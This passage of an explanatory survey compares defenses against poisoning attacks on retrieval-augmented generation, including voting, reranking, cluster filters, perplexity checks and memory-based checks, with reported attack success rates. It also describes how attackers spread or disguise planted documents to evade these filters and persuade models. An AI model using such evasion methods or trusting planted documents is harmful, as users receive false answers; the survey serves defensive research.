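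Reading ten passages instead of five helped because the attacker had only one document, so the extra passages could only add votes from clean documents. Reading ten passages took ten times as long as the undefended system, and reading five took five times as long.

### Chunking and reranking

Many of these experiments feed the model whatever a single embedding search returns. Deployed systems often also split long documents into chunks before indexing them and pass the search results to a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each chunk together and scores how well they match.

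Chunking and reranking both hinder attacks that target only the first search. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three published attacks on six models and three datasets. The attacks succeeded on 84% to 96% of questions with the retriever alone, but on only 12% to 37% with chunking and reranking added. On NQ with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. Nie and colleagues explain that the attacks optimize whole documents, while the system ranks chunks. When they split PoisonedRAG's documents into 128-character chunks, the best chunk typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question.

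They then built an attack that takes both steps into account, and it succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions in the full pipeline. A version optimized only for the first search succeeded on 14% with GPT-4o on NQ, so the attack's strength came from knowing about the later steps. It didn't need the system's exact settings, although in the main tests the attacker had an open reranker from the same family as the target's. Using small chunks and embedding the whole document before splitting it lowered the success rate, but only to between 70% and 77%.

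Qian found a much smaller effect. A small reranker cut the attack success rate on NQ from 57.5% to 46.8%. An attack that took the reranker into account raised the rate to 51.2%, but optimizing each document took 42 minutes instead of 15. Combining keyword search with the reranker lowered the rate to 41.5%, or 44.1% against an adaptive attack. Larger rerankers kept out more planted documents, but Qian ran the adaptive attack only against the smallest.

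The results of the two studies differ widely. This could be because Nie and colleagues split documents into chunks while Qian didn't, or because Qian's attack starts from a passage that already ranks first for the question, so a reranker is less likely to reject it. In both studies, reranking hurts attackers who ignore it more than those who plan for it.

A reranker is also vulnerable to flooding because it scores each chunk separately, with no reward for variety, and prefers chunks that answer the question directly. A set of planted chunks that do this can all rank high. But the reranker also promotes legitimate chunks that answer the question, which raises the number of votes the attacker has to beat.

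Combining these steps with voting works better than any one of them alone. With keyword search, a reranker and separate reading of ten passages, Qian's attack succeeded on 21.3% of questions, but responses took eleven times as long as usual. That test had only one planted document per question, so it doesn't show how well the combination would work against many.

### Removing copies and limiting sources

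A defense can try to reduce the attacker's votes by removing near-identical documents, but deleting exact duplicates doesn't stop PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts make the same claim in different wording. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses planted texts that must share little wording with one another. ("Sybil" refers to one actor posing as many.) Filters that compare words did not recognize these texts as copies, and filters that compare embeddings caught more of them only by also removing more honest documents. Honest documents on the same question also resemble one another, which is a problem for filters such as RAGDefender and GuardRAG that look for suspiciously similar documents.

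Agreement can also hide planted documents from a test that removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose removal changes the answer. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that this test fails when two or more planted documents support the same false claim, because the answer stays the same whichever one the system removes. The proposed remedy is to repeat the removal in several rounds.

Other detectors have the opposite problem. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes one whose detection rate at default settings was 88% when all five retrieved documents were poisoned, 23% when three were, and 10% when one was. Looser settings raised the rate to 90% for three poisoned documents. A detector tuned for a full takeover of the results may therefore miss an attack that poisons fewer documents but still enough to win a vote.

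Limiting how many results can come from one source doesn't require detecting similar documents. With at most two documents per source in the top ten, an attacker who needs five places has to control three sources. How much this helps depends on what counts as a source and how hard it is to create one. In a company's files, where each document belongs to a known employee, a cap could stop one insider from filling the results. On the open web, where anyone can register more domains, it mostly adds expense. Benchmarks such as NQ can't be used to test a per-website cap because their whole corpus comes from Wikipedia.

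### Retrieving more documents

Reading more documents dilutes a fixed number of planted ones. Tan and colleagues rely on this in PRA-RAG, which retrieves a few more documents than it needs. But the extra documents help a vote only if they answer the question. If 30% of honest documents do and five documents are planted, an operator needs 22 documents in total before the honest votes outnumber the planted ones. The real number is probably higher, because documents further down the list tend to be less relevant.

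Retrieving more documents to dilute the planted ones works poorly unless the system also takes a vote among the documents. Zhou and colleagues kept five planted documents per question on NQ and let Llama-3.1-8B read up to 20 documents at once. Without a defense, the attack still succeeded on 60% to 90% of questions.

RobustRAG would need new settings to benefit from retrieving more documents. With $\beta$ fixed at 3, five planted documents get their answer past the threshold whether the system retrieves 10 documents or 100, and the extra benign documents only ensure that the true answer passes too. Raising $\beta$ would filter out the false answer, but it would also remove the true answer on questions with few useful documents.

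Reading each document separately also takes longer as the list grows, because each document needs its own call to the model. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, RobustRAG took about 12 times as long as an undefended system on NQ. Detectors may also get worse with longer lists. With the number of planted documents fixed at five, the detector that traces token influence had a false-positive rate of 13% when the system retrieved five documents, 58% with ten and 85% with twenty. An attacker can also respond to a longer list by planting more documents, which is easy where anyone can add text.

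### Giving higher ranks more weight

ReliabilityRAG prioritizes higher-ranked documents, which helps when the planted ones are at the bottom of the list, because a few legitimate documents can then outweigh many planted ones.

Weighting votes by rank helps the attacker when the planted documents are at the top. Suppose each document's vote is weighted by one divided by its rank, and five planted documents hold the first five places of ten. Even if all five honest documents answer correctly, the planted ones have 78% of the total weight, whereas equal votes would have produced a tie. The ranks measured in *PURPOSE* suggest that planted documents usually take the top places in a system that searches by embeddings alone. PoisonedRAG's texts had the best average ranks, but the other three attacks compared also averaged between 1.0 and 1.9 out of five.

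Adding a reranker doesn't necessarily change this, since an attacker who targets the reranker also tries to get documents to the top of its list. Weighting by rank makes more sense when the ranking depends on something the attacker can't write into a document, such as the established reputation of the site that published it.

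## Filtering documents that look alike

An attacker who floods the search results with planted documents wins votes but also leaves a pattern that a filter can look for. Documents that support the same false answer to the same question have nearly the same meaning, so their embeddings tend to lie close together. On MS MARCO, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between honest ones. Jiao and colleagues checked 900 cases, covering three attacks on three datasets. In 896 of them the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones, and in 862 they all fell into a single cluster.

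A filter can delete a group of similar documents before the model reads anything. Unlike a vote, this can work even when most of the retrieved documents are poisoned. But the poisoned documents have to resemble each other, and the filter has to distinguish them from legitimate documents that also resemble each other.

### Splitting the results into two clusters

Before TrustRAG checks documents against the model's own knowledge, it filters them by their embeddings. It divides the embeddings into two clusters with an algorithm called K-means. K-means returns two clusters even when no document is poisoned, so TrustRAG also measures how much wording the documents share, using a score called ROUGE, before it drops any.

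Zhou and colleagues report the filter's F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned documents it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, with 100 as a perfect score. On NQ, the filter scored 97.5 when all the documents were poisoned and 3.1 when one in five was. A single planted document has no near-copy beside it, so the filter has no cluster to find, and any protection has to come from the later check or the clean documents.

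The high score is also less impressive than it looks, because when every document is poisoned, every flag is correct and a filter that deleted everything would score 100.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing filter, suggests that TrustRAG deletes too much. In its test against PoisonedRAG on NQ, TrustRAG caught 94% of the planted texts but also flagged 55% of the honest ones. With no attack, TrustRAG flagged 20% of honest texts on NQ, 33% on HotpotQA and 47% on MS MARCO.

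### Estimating how many documents to remove

RAGDefender, the system that Kim and colleagues built, first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every passage on its own and keeps merging the closest groups.
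2. It picks the five most important words in the retrieved set, using a standard word-weighting formula, and counts the passages that contain at least three of them.
3. If more than half of the passages do, it assumes that the larger group is the poisoned one. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of that group is its estimate, $N$.
4. It takes the $N(N-1)/2$ most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if $N$ is 1. Each passage gets a score, the sum of the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to, and the $N$ passages with the highest scores are out.

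For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender uses a different estimate because the honest passages vary more. It counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both unusually high.

The last step uses the size of the group but not its membership, so it can correct a bad split. On NQ with six planted passages for every genuine one, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions with the grouping alone, 52% with the ranking alone and 5% with both.

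In the best-known result, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered NQ questions from 20 planted passages and five honest ones. The attack success rate was 0.89 with no defense, 0.69 with RobustRAG and 0.02 with RAGDefender. Only one of the five honest passages contained the answer, so RobustRAG had at most one useful vote against 20, far outside the conditions it was designed for. RAGDefender's result is still strong, and the model also answered well from the passages left after filtering. With GPT-4o in the same setup, accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack was 73% with RAGDefender and 18% with RobustRAG.

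RAGDefender also deletes honest passages. With 20 planted passages and five honest ones, it caught 94% of the planted passages, or about 19, and its average estimate of the number to remove was 21.4. It must therefore have removed between two and three honest passages on average. This did little harm because four of the five honest passages were irrelevant.

The smaller of two groups always contains at least one passage, so $N$ is never zero and the filter removes something even from clean results. On NQ, Kim and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by 2% for Gemini and had no measurable effect on the other models. If $N$ is 1, step 4 uses only the most similar pair, and both passages in it get the same score. The filter therefore removes a lone planted passage only if it is in that pair and loses the tie-break. In the one test with a single planted passage, on HotpotQA with the small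 open model Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

Results also varied with the RAG system the filter was used in. In a design called BlendedRAG, with six planted passages for every legitimate one, the attack still succeeded on 62% of NQ questions and 78% of MS MARCO questions after filtering. Kim and colleagues add that performance may be inconsistent when a system retrieves more than ten passages, which is a drawback because retrieving more is one of the standard defenses against flooding. However, RAGDefender makes no extra calls to the language model and took 0.8 seconds per question, compared with 9.6 for RobustRAG.

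### Removing one tight group

GuardRAG, from Jiao and colleagues, retrieves ten documents instead of the standard five. When two documents are near-duplicates (cosine similarity of 0.98 or more), it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then clusters the remaining documents, setting the distance limit separately for each question.

To set the limit, GuardRAG measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances and takes the midpoint of the largest jump. In one example, the five planted documents had nearest-neighbor distances of 0.32 to 0.36, and the next distance was 0.61. The limit was therefore 0.49, so the planted documents formed a cluster and the others stayed separate. If the midpoint exceeds 0.702, a cap estimated from clean search results, GuardRAG doesn't cluster the documents.

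Each cluster $C$ of at least three documents then gets a suspicion score,

$$S = r \cdot \log(|C|+1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $r$ is the similarity between the question and the cluster's center, $\sigma$ is the average distance of its documents from that center, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight cluster close to the question scores highest. GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score, and only that one.

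The table gives attack success rates on NQ when every defense received the same ten candidates.

| Model | Planted | No defense | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | GuardRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 22% | 24% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 40% | 30% | 37% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 68% | 30% | 14% | 4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 | 80% | 76% | 30% | 2% |

Most of the protection comes from the clustering. With three planted documents on HotpotQA, retrieving ten documents instead of five without filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 76% to 74%. With filtering, the rate was 8% for five documents and 3% for ten. Retrieving more documents matters more for accuracy, which rose from 60% to 86% when GuardRAG filtered ten documents instead of five, because more legitimate evidence was left after the deletion.

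The minimum cluster size of three protects legitimate documents, but it also lets one or two planted documents through unless they fall into a larger cluster. An attacker who knows the rule would therefore plant two. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to use when few poisoned documents are retrieved.

### Keeping the center and dropping the outliers

Unlike defenses that filter out documents that look alike, *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that most of the documents are honest and treats the ones that stand apart as poisoned. It compares documents by their effect on a second model, the surrogate encoder, rather than by their ordinary embeddings. It first feeds the question into the encoder and records the encoder's internal state, a long list of numbers. It then feeds in the question together with each document and records how far the state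 moves. The idea is that this movement reflects the document's claims about the question, which are harder for an attacker to disguise than its wording.

RAGSentinel subtracts the average movement, because all the documents share a topic and would otherwise look alike. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. A minority of outliers can't move this point far. RAGSentinel scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbors, and gives the model only the lowest-scoring documents, at most half of the total.

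With Mistral-7B and one planted document in ten, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 40% to 4%, while RobustRAG cut it to 11%. On MS MARCO, RobustRAG did slightly better, with 3% against RAGSentinel's 5%. When there was no attack, RAGSentinel lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA, probably because it discards half of the evidence.

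More planted documents make it worse. Averaged over three datasets, the attack success rate was 6% with one planted document in ten, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. In all four cases the honest documents were still a majority. Quan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps only honest documents under certain conditions, and part of the proof helps to explain the decline. If $k$ documents include $k'$ planted ones, the median lies within

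$$\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta$$

of the honest center, where $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between any two honest documents. For ten documents the factor is 1.25 with one planted and 5 with four. The proof also assumes that every planted document is some minimum distance from every honest one in the encoder's internal state, and nothing guarantees this for a particular false claim.

The paper's worked examples don't quite fit its method. They list scores of up to 3.96, but the score is a weighted average of cosine distances, which cannot exceed 2.

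Cluster filters such as TrustRAG's miss a lone planted document but catch a full set, whereas RAGSentinel catches a lone document but becomes less effective as the number grows. An operator doesn't know in advance how many documents an attacker has planted, so RAGDefender uses a word count to guess the number.

### Checking each document on its own

Cheng and colleagues avoid the counting problem by not comparing documents with each other. Their filter, RAGuard, shares only its name with the 2026 test that removes documents in turn. It retrieves 15 texts for a system that will use five, splits each text in half and measures the perplexity of both halves with GPT-2, a small older model. It deletes a text if one half is much less predictable than the other, if either half is very unpredictable, or if the text is too similar to the question. The thresholds come from 1,000 texts drawn at random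 from the corpus.

Against PoisonedRAG, the filter caught between 92% and 96% of the planted texts on NQ, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, and wrongly removed 3% to 10% of the clean ones. Filtering by the perplexity of the whole text caught only 59% of the planted texts on NQ and flagged 70% of the clean ones. RAGuard's detection rate stayed about the same as the number of planted texts per question changed, as expected from a filter that checks each text separately. Accuracy began to fall above seven planted texts, because most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts in the corpus.

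These results call for some caution. Random texts from the corpus are rarely relevant to the question, so any text that ranks in the top 15 out of millions should be more similar to the question than nearly all of them. Applied as written, the similarity rule would therefore delete almost every retrieved text, including the legitimate ones. The actual implementation presumably sets the threshold differently. The reported accuracy also looks too high. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 with RAGuard reportedly answered every NQ question correctly, while PaLM 2 scored 70% on the same 100 questions in Zou and colleagues' test.

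### Agreeing on an answer without looking alike

An attacker who knows about cluster filters wants the planted documents to agree on the answer and differ in everything else. But they all have to rank highly for the same question, which limits how far apart their embeddings can be. If two documents, planted or honest, each have a cosine similarity of $s$ with the question, their similarity with each other is at least $2s^2-1$. That is 0.62 when $s$ is 0.9 but slightly below zero when $s$ is 0.7, so retrieval forces planted documents to look alike only if they have to be very close to the question.

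The teams that proposed these filters ran all of the adaptive tests on them. The table compares three of these tests with the ordinary attack on the same defense.

| Defense | Setting | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGDefender | MS MARCO, two planted passages per honest one | 4–10% | 5–15% |
| GuardRAG | HotpotQA, five planted documents | 6% | 6% and 23% |
| RAGSentinel | Three datasets, one planted document in ten | 4–9% | 3–11% |

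Kim and colleagues tried planted passages chosen to be as dissimilar as possible (15%), synonyms (12%), different sentence structures (8%) and a mixture (13%). They suggest that synonyms help little because the passages must keep the question's key terms. In a separate test on NQ, the attacker planted several groups of passages, each supporting a different wrong answer, with ten planted passages for every honest one. The attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a defense.

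GuardRAG's two tests gave very different results. In the milder one, the attacker split five planted documents into a group of three and a group of two, and GuardRAG removed 99% of them. But GuardRAG deletes only one cluster, so if the groups had been separate clusters, it could have removed only three of the five documents, or 60%. It must have treated them as one cluster, so this test provides little evidence about how it handles a real split.

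In the harder test, the attacker wrote 15 candidate documents and used feedback from the defense to choose the five that were least concentrated while still ranking well. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the planted documents, the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, and accuracy was 64%. Spreading the documents out had few other drawbacks for the attacker. At least three of the five reached the top ten on 93% of questions, and the attack succeeded 77% of the time against an undefended system, about the same as in the milder test. Fifteen candidates is a small search, and a larger one might do better.

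For RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every step of the algorithm but not which surrogate encoder the defender uses. The attacker generated 50 candidates and chose the one best suited to evade a particular step. One attack imitated the honest center, another stayed just under a limit on how much a single document can count, and the third tried to move the encoder's state only in directions the filter ignores. The highest success rate was 11%, on HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Quan and colleagues say RAGSentinel was the strongest defense in all settings, but RobustRAG held the same attacks to success rates of 3% or 4% on MS MARCO, with higher accuracy.

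The attacker in these tests used BGE-M3 to imitate the defender's encoder, and BGE-M3 is also RAGSentinel's default. If the defender used the default, the attacker had the right encoder, which makes the test harder for the defense than described. The test was easy in other ways, since the attacker planted only one document and chose it from finished texts instead of optimizing one against the whole filter.

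Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two adaptive attacks that used machine and human rewriting of the planted texts, and report that it remained effective. Rewriting is the obvious response to a perplexity-based filter because it makes a text read more naturally.

Some filters use the internal workings of the model that writes the answer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt affects the next word. If a few planted documents control the answer, they tend to receive more attention than the rest, so the filter removes documents with unusually high attention. The same team then built attacks that hide this difference, which succeeded up to 35% of the time. A single planted document is harder to hide than several, because it has to outweigh all the other documents by itself.

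### When honest documents look alike

Cluster filters can wrongly flag legitimate pages as a coordinated attack, especially when the pages repeat a well-known fact. News sites, for example, often rewrite the same agency report.

Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding correct passages to clean search results. Accuracy stayed at 90% when they added near-identical copies, because GuardRAG deletes duplicates before it clusters. Paraphrases survived that step and formed tight clusters. GuardRAG then deleted 36% of the honest documents, and accuracy fell to 72% with no attacker involved. RAGDefender may be vulnerable in the same way, since it assumes the larger group is poisoned whenever most passages share the same few words.

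If a vote follows the filter, these deletions also remove votes for the true answer.

Filtering can also remove honest documents along with the planted ones. In one example from Jiao and colleagues, the question is which county a small town in Pennsylvania belongs to. Five planted documents gave the wrong county and four honest ones gave the right one, but all nine were about the same town and used similar words. GuardRAG put them in one cluster and deleted it, which left only an irrelevant page of apartment listings. The model still gave the right county, presumably because it already knew the answer. On a question it couldn't answer from its own knowledge, deleting the honest documents would have left it with no useful evidence.

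## Checking documents against what the model already knows

When GuardRAG deleted every useful page about the Pennsylvania town, the model still named the right county, apparently from memory. A prior-based defense deliberately uses that memory to judge which documents to trust. An attacker who can only add documents to the corpus can't change what the model learned in training.

### How AstuteRAG combines memory and documents

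Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, mainly studied bad search results rather than attacks. They collected 1,042 questions with ten Google results each and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the documents. On 19.2% of the questions, one answer was right and the other wrong. The answer without documents was right in 47.4% of these cases, so a system that always relied on the documents, or always on the model's memory, would get about half of them wrong.

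AstuteRAG therefore has the model judge each conflict. The model first writes a passage that answers the question from memory. The prompt tells it to be accurate and lets it reply that it doesn't know. With the default limit of one passage per question, it wrote 0.69 passages on average, so it wrote none for about 31% of questions.

The system then adds the memory passage to the retrieved ones and labels each by its source. The model groups and summarizes passages that agree, puts conflicting passages into separate groups, and drops irrelevant ones. It also records which passages each group came from. The system can repeat this step but by default does it once.

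Finally, the model proposes an answer from each group, gives it a confidence score and picks the best-supported one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the criteria as the source of the information, confirmation by other sources, how often the information appears, how thorough it is, and the model's own confidence. The model weighs these criteria in writing, without a formula. AstuteRAG has no certificate and no cap on a single document's influence like the one RobustRAG's keyword count provides.

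Two worked examples from Wang and colleagues show how a model can weigh retrieved passages against its own memory. Asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote from memory that it was Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, the correct answer, and the model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in the year *Titanic* was nominated, the model named Jack Nicholson from memory, one retrieved passage agreed, and the model was 100% confident. In these examples, the model can abandon its own answer when four passages agree on another, and can become certain of it when a single passage agrees. The model would have no obvious way to tell four planted passages from the four genuine ones about Jason Lee.

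AstuteRAG chose the right side in about 80% of the conflicts. Its overall accuracy with Claude was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG and 54.5% for the model without documents. In a separate test where none of the retrieved documents helped, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the model without documents, while AstuteRAG nearly matched it.

Removing the source labels lowered accuracy with Gemini 1.5 Pro only from 59.2% to 58.6%, which suggests that the model treats its memory largely as one more passage. Wang and colleagues also had a model grade the intermediate steps, and it approved 98% of the groupings and 95% of the confidence scores. But the grader checked only whether each score matched the evidence behind it, so a high score for a false answer would pass if the answer had plenty of planted support.

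### TrustRAG's second stage

After its cluster filter, TrustRAG has the model write one passage of under 50 words from memory. Zhou and colleagues chose a single passage because generating several varied ones sometimes produced invented content in their early experiments. The model then consolidates this passage with the documents that survived the filter. To counter prompt injection, it discards any document that dictates an answer without supporting it. When documents conflict, it keeps the most consistent and best-supported information and discards the rest, whereas AstuteRAG keeps conflicting groups until the final comparison.

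In the last step, the model answers from either its own memory or the consolidated documents, not both. Zhou and colleagues contrast this single pass with AstuteRAG's repeated refinement, although AstuteRAG also uses one memory passage and one round by default. In their timings, both systems made three model calls per question and took about twice as long as an undefended system.

*TRIS* (2026), a newer defense, also combines this kind of check with clustering, and adds a filter that looks for the structure of an attack. Its premise is that a planted document must satisfy several constraints at once, including being plausible given what the model knows.

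### What the memory adds

Zhou and colleagues measured what each part of TrustRAG contributes by removing parts one at a time and rerunning the PoisonedRAG attack with Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset | Planted documents | Full TrustRAG | Without the model's memory | Without the cluster filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | 1 | 9% | 34% | 18% |
| NQ | 5 | 2% | 3% | 39% |
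| HotpotQA | 1 | 18% | 32% | 34% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 4% | 6% | 56% |
| MS MARCO | 1 | 11% | 35% | 11% |
| MS MARCO | 5 | 5% | 6% | 47% |

The model's own knowledge matters most against a single planted document, which the filter usually misses. When the defense did not use that knowledge, accuracy on NQ with one planted document fell from 82% to 50%. Against five planted documents, the filter provides most of the protection and the model's knowledge makes little difference.

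Without the filter, the model's memory must outweigh all five documents, and the attack succeeds on 39% to 56% of questions, still far below the 97% to 99% for an undefended system. In the earlier odds illustration, five false documents also outweighed a 9 to 1 prior.

Memory also improved accuracy when there was no attack, from 64% to 82% on NQ and from 75% to 85% on MS MARCO. One reason may be that Llama could answer 70% of the NQ questions and 75% of the MS MARCO questions without any documents, and such familiar questions favor a defense that relies on memory.

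Zhou and colleagues also tested whether planted documents that varied in meaning, reasoning and style would get past the filter. On HotpotQA with Mistral-Nemo, planted documents made up 88% of the search results and still 50% after filtering, but the attack succeeded on only 18% of questions, compared with 22% without the filter. They conclude that the attacker faces a trade-off, since varying the documents helps them get past the filter but makes them less convincing to the model.

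The evidence for the second half of that trade-off is weak. Without the filter, similar documents succeeded on 27% of the HotpotQA questions, five points more than varied ones. The gap was larger on NQ (28% against 12%), but there the varied documents made up only 29% of the search results, so many of them never reached the model. The test also targeted the filter, not the memory check, because the planted documents still gave the same kind of false answer, which conflicted with the model's memory as much as before.

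### AstuteRAG against five planted documents

AstuteRAG has no cluster filter, so Zhou and colleagues' tests with five planted documents show how well its memory check works when nearly everything the model retrieves is false. The table compares AstuteRAG's results with each model's accuracy without documents.

| Dataset | Model | Correct from memory alone | Correct with AstuteRAG | ASR with AstuteRAG | ASR with no defense |
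| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57% | 30% | 61% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 48% | 41% | 99% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 64% | 66% | 35% | 92% |
| NQ | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 70% | 44% | 46% | 88% |
| NQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 61% | 29% | 98% |
| NQ | GPT-4o | 76% | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| MS MARCO | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 70% | 37% | 59% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | GPT-4o | 80% | 67% | 24% | 66% |

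The table leaves out Llama on MS MARCO, where Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 73%. Every result in that row is identical to their row for a different defense on HotpotQA, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

On NQ, GPT-4o was as accurate under attack as it was from memory, and it gave the attacker's answer to all the remaining questions. The results on HotpotQA were nearly the same. The percentages don't show that GPT-4o got the same questions right in both cases, but the simplest explanation is that it kept its own answer when it had one and accepted the planted answer when it didn't.

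Mistral-Nemo, by contrast, answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly on its own but only 30% with AstuteRAG under attack. A model can therefore know the right answer and still give a wrong one when five documents agree on it, much as the four honest passages overrode Claude's memory of Zachary Levi.

Neither system's check is clearly better. With five planted documents and no cluster filter, the attack on Mistral-Nemo succeeded on 27% of HotpotQA questions against TrustRAG's second stage and 61% against AstuteRAG. With Llama, the rates were 56% for TrustRAG's second stage and 41% for AstuteRAG.

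### Four weaknesses an attacker can exploit

A model can check a document against its own knowledge only if it knows something about the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82% of TriviaQA questions without documents, but only 30% of those in PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects. If a model initially considers the true and false answers equally likely, a single false document that triples the odds of the false answer makes it 75% likely. On RAMDocs, a benchmark with misleading and irrelevant documents, a model without documents scored 5.8%. Zhou and colleagues report that AstuteRAG with Llama-3.3-70B scored 31.8% on this benchmark, no better than an undefended system, which scored 32.6%.

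The false claim may also be too close to the model's prior to count as a conflict. AstuteRAG lets the model decide which passages are consistent, so the model might group a passage containing a slightly wrong date with its own memory. That group would then appear to have support from both memory and retrieval, the combination that led to 100% confidence in Jack Nicholson. In the earlier treaty example, one false document was enough to bring the odds for 1849 to even.

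A planted document can also explain why it contradicts the model's memory. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes earlier attacks that call the known answer outdated or cite authorities for the new one. The model can still detect the contradiction, but the explanation can lead it to trust the document anyway. Claims that an answer is outdated are often true, because facts change after a model's training ends. If the model accepts the explanation, it gives up the 9 to 1 prior odds in favor of its remembered answer, and the document counts as much as it would on a question with no prior.

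Finally, the model's prior belief may be false, either through an ordinary mistake or because someone planted text in the training data. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the false answer and each honest document cuts them by a factor of three, the false answer still has a probability of 75% after one document and 50% after two. A planted document that repeats the model's mistake agrees with what the model already believes, so the check helps the attacker.

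Even without an attacker, such a defense can reject true news that contradicts the model's outdated knowledge. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports a test without planted documents in which TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents retrieved for NeoQA, a benchmark on which the model scored only 3% from memory. Accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, though TrustRAG's cluster filter may account for part of that loss. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer 37% of the questions without documents, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%, so testing on familiar questions can hide much of the loss.

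## Questions the model cannot answer on its own

NeoQA, where the model knew almost none of the answers, consists of no-prior questions, the field's term for questions on which the model has no reliable answer of its own. Some no-prior questions concern obscure facts, such as the founding year of a small museum, which the training data may mention once or not at all. Others concern events after training ended, for which the model may have no answer or an old one, such as the name of a former minister. Private information, such as a company's refund rules, doesn't normally appear in training data. The model also doesn't know newly coined names, such as those of new products, although it may guess their meaning from the words that make them up. A larger model may know more obscure facts, but size doesn't help with private information or later events.

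### How knowledge falls with popularity

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA to measure how a subject's popularity affects a model's ability to answer questions about it. They turned facts from the database Wikidata into 14,000 questions and used monthly Wikipedia page views as a measure of each subject's popularity. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly without documents. Model size made little difference on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

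Even these scores overstate what the models knew, because some answers are easy to guess. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and models asked for a color tended to give the most common one.

Retrieval helped most where the model's own memory was weakest. On the same 4,000 questions, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieved text beat GPT-3 without it. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed retrieving documents only for unpopular subjects, which raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. The scheme also keeps planted documents away from questions the model can answer itself, but they can still affect its answers to the rest.

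Newer models know more, but they still know less about rare subjects than about common ones. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked three language models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Another language model split each response into 20 to 35 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims that passed.

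| Subject | GPT-5, popular | GPT-5, rare | Llama-3-8B, popular | Llama-3-8B, rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 58% | 25% |
| Disasters | 88% | 63% | 72% | 43% |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 53% | 32% |

The size of the gap depends partly on the checker. When the checker could also use pages from a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gap shrank from 14–25 points to 8–14, mostly because its scores on popular subjects fell. On the other hand, Braslavski and colleagues left out subjects with very short Wikipedia articles, so the rarest subjects are missing.

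The pattern varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall (the share of facts about a subject that a model gives) and precision (the share of its claims that are correct). From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision instead rose from 37% on rare subjects to 48% on popular ones.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Models of the same size did not measurably improve from one generation to the next. Li argues that a model has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a student contest began, because it can't work it out. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding, since larger models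 know more obscure facts but still not all of them. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

A model may also store a fact that it can't produce when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text from the article. They counted it as known only if the model also answered differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as which band first played at a venue and where that band first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Popular and rare facts differed by a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall.

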